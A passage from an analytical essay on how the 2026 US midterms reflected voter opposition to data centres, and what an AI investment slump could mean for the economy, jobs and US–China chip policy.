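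Across the 40 measures, voters approved 27 limits on data centres, including 17 full or partial bans, and rejected 13 proposals that favoured them. The exception to this pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of large projects. Nine of the 40 measures had no legal force.

These towns were not typical of the country. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they came from places where people had already organised. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), published by an outlet that campaigns against the industry, reports that about 266,000 people voted on the measures and 77% chose restrictions.

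Wider polls also show opposition, though how much depends on the question. Pew found that six in ten Americans would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% opposed a data centre in their community. In Ohio, 55% opposed local construction in one poll, while 71% supported a temporary statewide ban in another, cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). People seem more willing to support a pause than to refuse a project outright.

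It is harder to say how many votes for Congress the issue decided. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but that figure would include people who support them. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points, but FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that a professor who had polled Ohioans on the subject cautioned against reading too much into the result. Brown was already well known as a former senator, and Democrats also gained seats in states where data centres were less prominent.

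Higher electricity bills were a common complaint. Electricity prices rose 0.9% in October, though data centres were only one possible cause. A new data centre raises prices where power plants are scarce, because everyone on the grid then bids for the same supply, but it can lower them where there is spare capacity, by spreading the fixed cost of power lines over more users. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and a dozen other states, attributed about $9 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024.

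Local bans have so far stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined power demand of 2.3 gigawatts. Developers expected to open 38 gigawatts of data centers by 2027. Opponents can also block or delay projects without a ban, through lawsuits and permit disputes. The research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in a few months of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

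The source of the harm helps explain why voters did not turn on China. When Chinese imports closed a furniture factory, politicians could blame a foreign competitor, but a data centre at the edge of town belongs to an American company. Trump appealed to national standing, promising to make the country the "AI capital of the world" and warning that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Most voters in the towns that held ballots were not persuaded, which is evidence that nationalism can't always redirect economic anger.

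These voters do not necessarily want a softer policy toward China. A person can oppose both a data centre in Ohio and the sale of advanced chips to Beijing. The Standard expects the new Democratic committee chairs to press for tighter chip controls, though it also thinks Congress could push the White House toward talks on AI safety.

### How far the economy rests on AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The total is a little over 2% of American output, although some of the money goes abroad.

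This spending shows up in the growth figures. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for July to September, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank by 3.3%. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes almost all the growth in business investment to AI and finds that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years.

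These numbers overstate the direct effect on output. A server built in Taiwan adds equally to American investment and to imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. AI also supports growth through share prices, because richer households spend more when their portfolios rise. Consumer spending, which is more than two-thirds of the economy, grew at a 4.2% rate, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The boom is also vulnerable because technology companies have borrowed heavily for projects with uncertain returns, as The Standard's *US economic growth accelerates in third quarter, up 3.4pc* points out.

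On 5 November, two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia fell 9.3%. The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026) puts the total loss at $3.2 trillion and attributes it to fears that the winning Democrats would slow data centre construction. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, had called for a "full-on pause" in frontier AI development, and Annie Andrews of South Carolina had proposed a two-year ban on new data centres.

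The election probably explains only part of the fall. Shares had risen strongly on 4 November, when investors already knew that Democrats had won. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* also mentions profit-taking, concern that technology shares were overpriced, and a disappointing forecast from the chip designer Qualcomm. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, ended the day nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). It fell 5.5% that day, so it must already have been about 7% below the record.

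Congress can't easily stop the boom. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats had won 54 seats with two still undecided, and Trump can veto what passes. State governors may have more influence. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres in the state, which has more than 400. Slowing AI might lower voters' electricity bills, but according to Hindustan Times it might also hurt many of those who asked for it, by reducing their pensions.

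### Whether AI is taking jobs

National figures show no mass unemployment from AI. Unemployment fell over the year to November 2026, and layoffs were unusually rare. But the workforce also shrank by about a million people over the same period, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. This makes the fall in unemployment less reassuring, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

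The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to compare jobs by how much of the work AI can do. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. A company can shrink its junior staff by not replacing people who leave, so a gap like this can open without many layoffs.

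Other causes could account for some of the gap. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so these cuts could be mistaken for an effect of AI. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves, so the result may already be out of date.

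AI also supports some jobs. The Straits Times reports that uncertainty, some of it about AI, is discouraging companies from filling vacancies, while AI investment is helping to limit job cuts. A slump in that investment would therefore eliminate jobs in construction and equipment quite quickly, and would not necessarily restore the junior office jobs.

Workers can also resent AI without losing a job to it. Hindustan Times reports that the share of American output going to pay and benefits is the lowest in 80 years of data. That share began falling long before modern AI, but shareholders have received most of the gains from the AI boom, which makes AI an obvious target for resentment.

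### Public money and the China argument

AI companies have asked for government help, arguing that China will win otherwise. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. It warned of an "electron gap", since China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States had added 51.

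David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a different argument for supporting the industry that November, saying that AI investment accounted for half of the country's growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. But he had also ruled out a federal bailout, on the grounds that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that the government was already propping it up through favourable policies and public contracts.

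Competition with China is a stronger argument for building power lines than for rescuing a particular company. New grid capacity would serve whichever developers survived, as well as factories and homes. If a developer goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy its data centres cheaply, as happened with fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of 2001. The case for a rescue is stronger if every developer loses its funding at once. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a long pause in American buying could let China catch up.

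Ding's research also gives reason to doubt that building more data centres is the best way to compete with China. If countries gain most from a technology by using it widely, spending on training engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt AI might do more.

### If AI investment fell sharply

*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect AI investment to stay strong in 2027. As a hypothetical, suppose the four big companies cut their $725 billion investment by 40%, or $290 billion. If half of that would have gone to imports and foreign projects, American output would fall by $145 billion, or nearly 0.5%.

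Falling share prices would probably do more damage. The $3.2 trillion loss on 5 November implies a stock market worth roughly $70 trillion, so a 20% fall would wipe out $14 trillion. If Americans own two-thirds of those shares and spend 2 to 3 cents less for each dollar they lose, consumer spending would drop by $190–280 billion, or 0.6–0.9% of output. The combined loss of more than 1% would not guarantee a recession, but layoffs and bad loans could turn it into one.

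The three views of rivalry make different predictions about what Washington would do next:

| View | Subsidies | Chip controls | Talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis and nationalism intensify rivalry | Rise, with China as the reason | Tighten, especially against famous Chinese companies | Stall, because a quarrel is useful |
| Hard times restrain rivalry | Stay small, because households need the money | Loosen, in exchange for sales or minerals | Expand, mainly on trade |
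| Power and technology drive rivalry | Rise if China keeps building | Stay or tighten, unless AI now seems less important | Continue only on shared dangers such as accidents |

Subsidies would be a poor test of the three views. Two of them predict an increase if China keeps investing, and a Congress with many critics of data centres might reject an increase for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Talks would not be a much better test, because governments can keep meeting without agreeing on anything.

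Decisions on chip licences would reveal more. If American data centres cancelled their orders, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to seek Chinese buyers. In Grieco's terms, the United States would gain more from each sale, while China's gain would stay about the same. The Commerce Department would have to decide within months whether to let China buy chips better than the H200.

If Washington gave approval in return for soybean purchases or rare earths and kept funding its own AI programmes, that would support the view that hard times restrain rivals. If it got nothing in return and also cut those programmes, that would suggest officials no longer thought AI was decisive, which the power view allows. A new ban on a well-known Chinese company would fit the view that crisis intensifies rivalry, but only if Chinese AI had not just improved.

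The test would work best if investment fell equally in both countries, because their relative strength would change little. If local opposition slowed only American construction, a government worried about the balance of power would also have reason to tighten controls, because it could no longer stay ahead by building faster. A simultaneous slump in China would bring conditions closer to those in which Davis and Pelc found governments most reluctant to start a trade war.

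The Trump administration's past behaviour suggests it would make a deal. It allowed sales of the H20 and H200 under much milder commercial pressure than this, and a slump would add to that pressure. The main reason for doubt is that Congress could write the existing limits into law if enough Republicans joined the Democrats to override a veto. The president would then have little to offer Beijing in exchange for its help.
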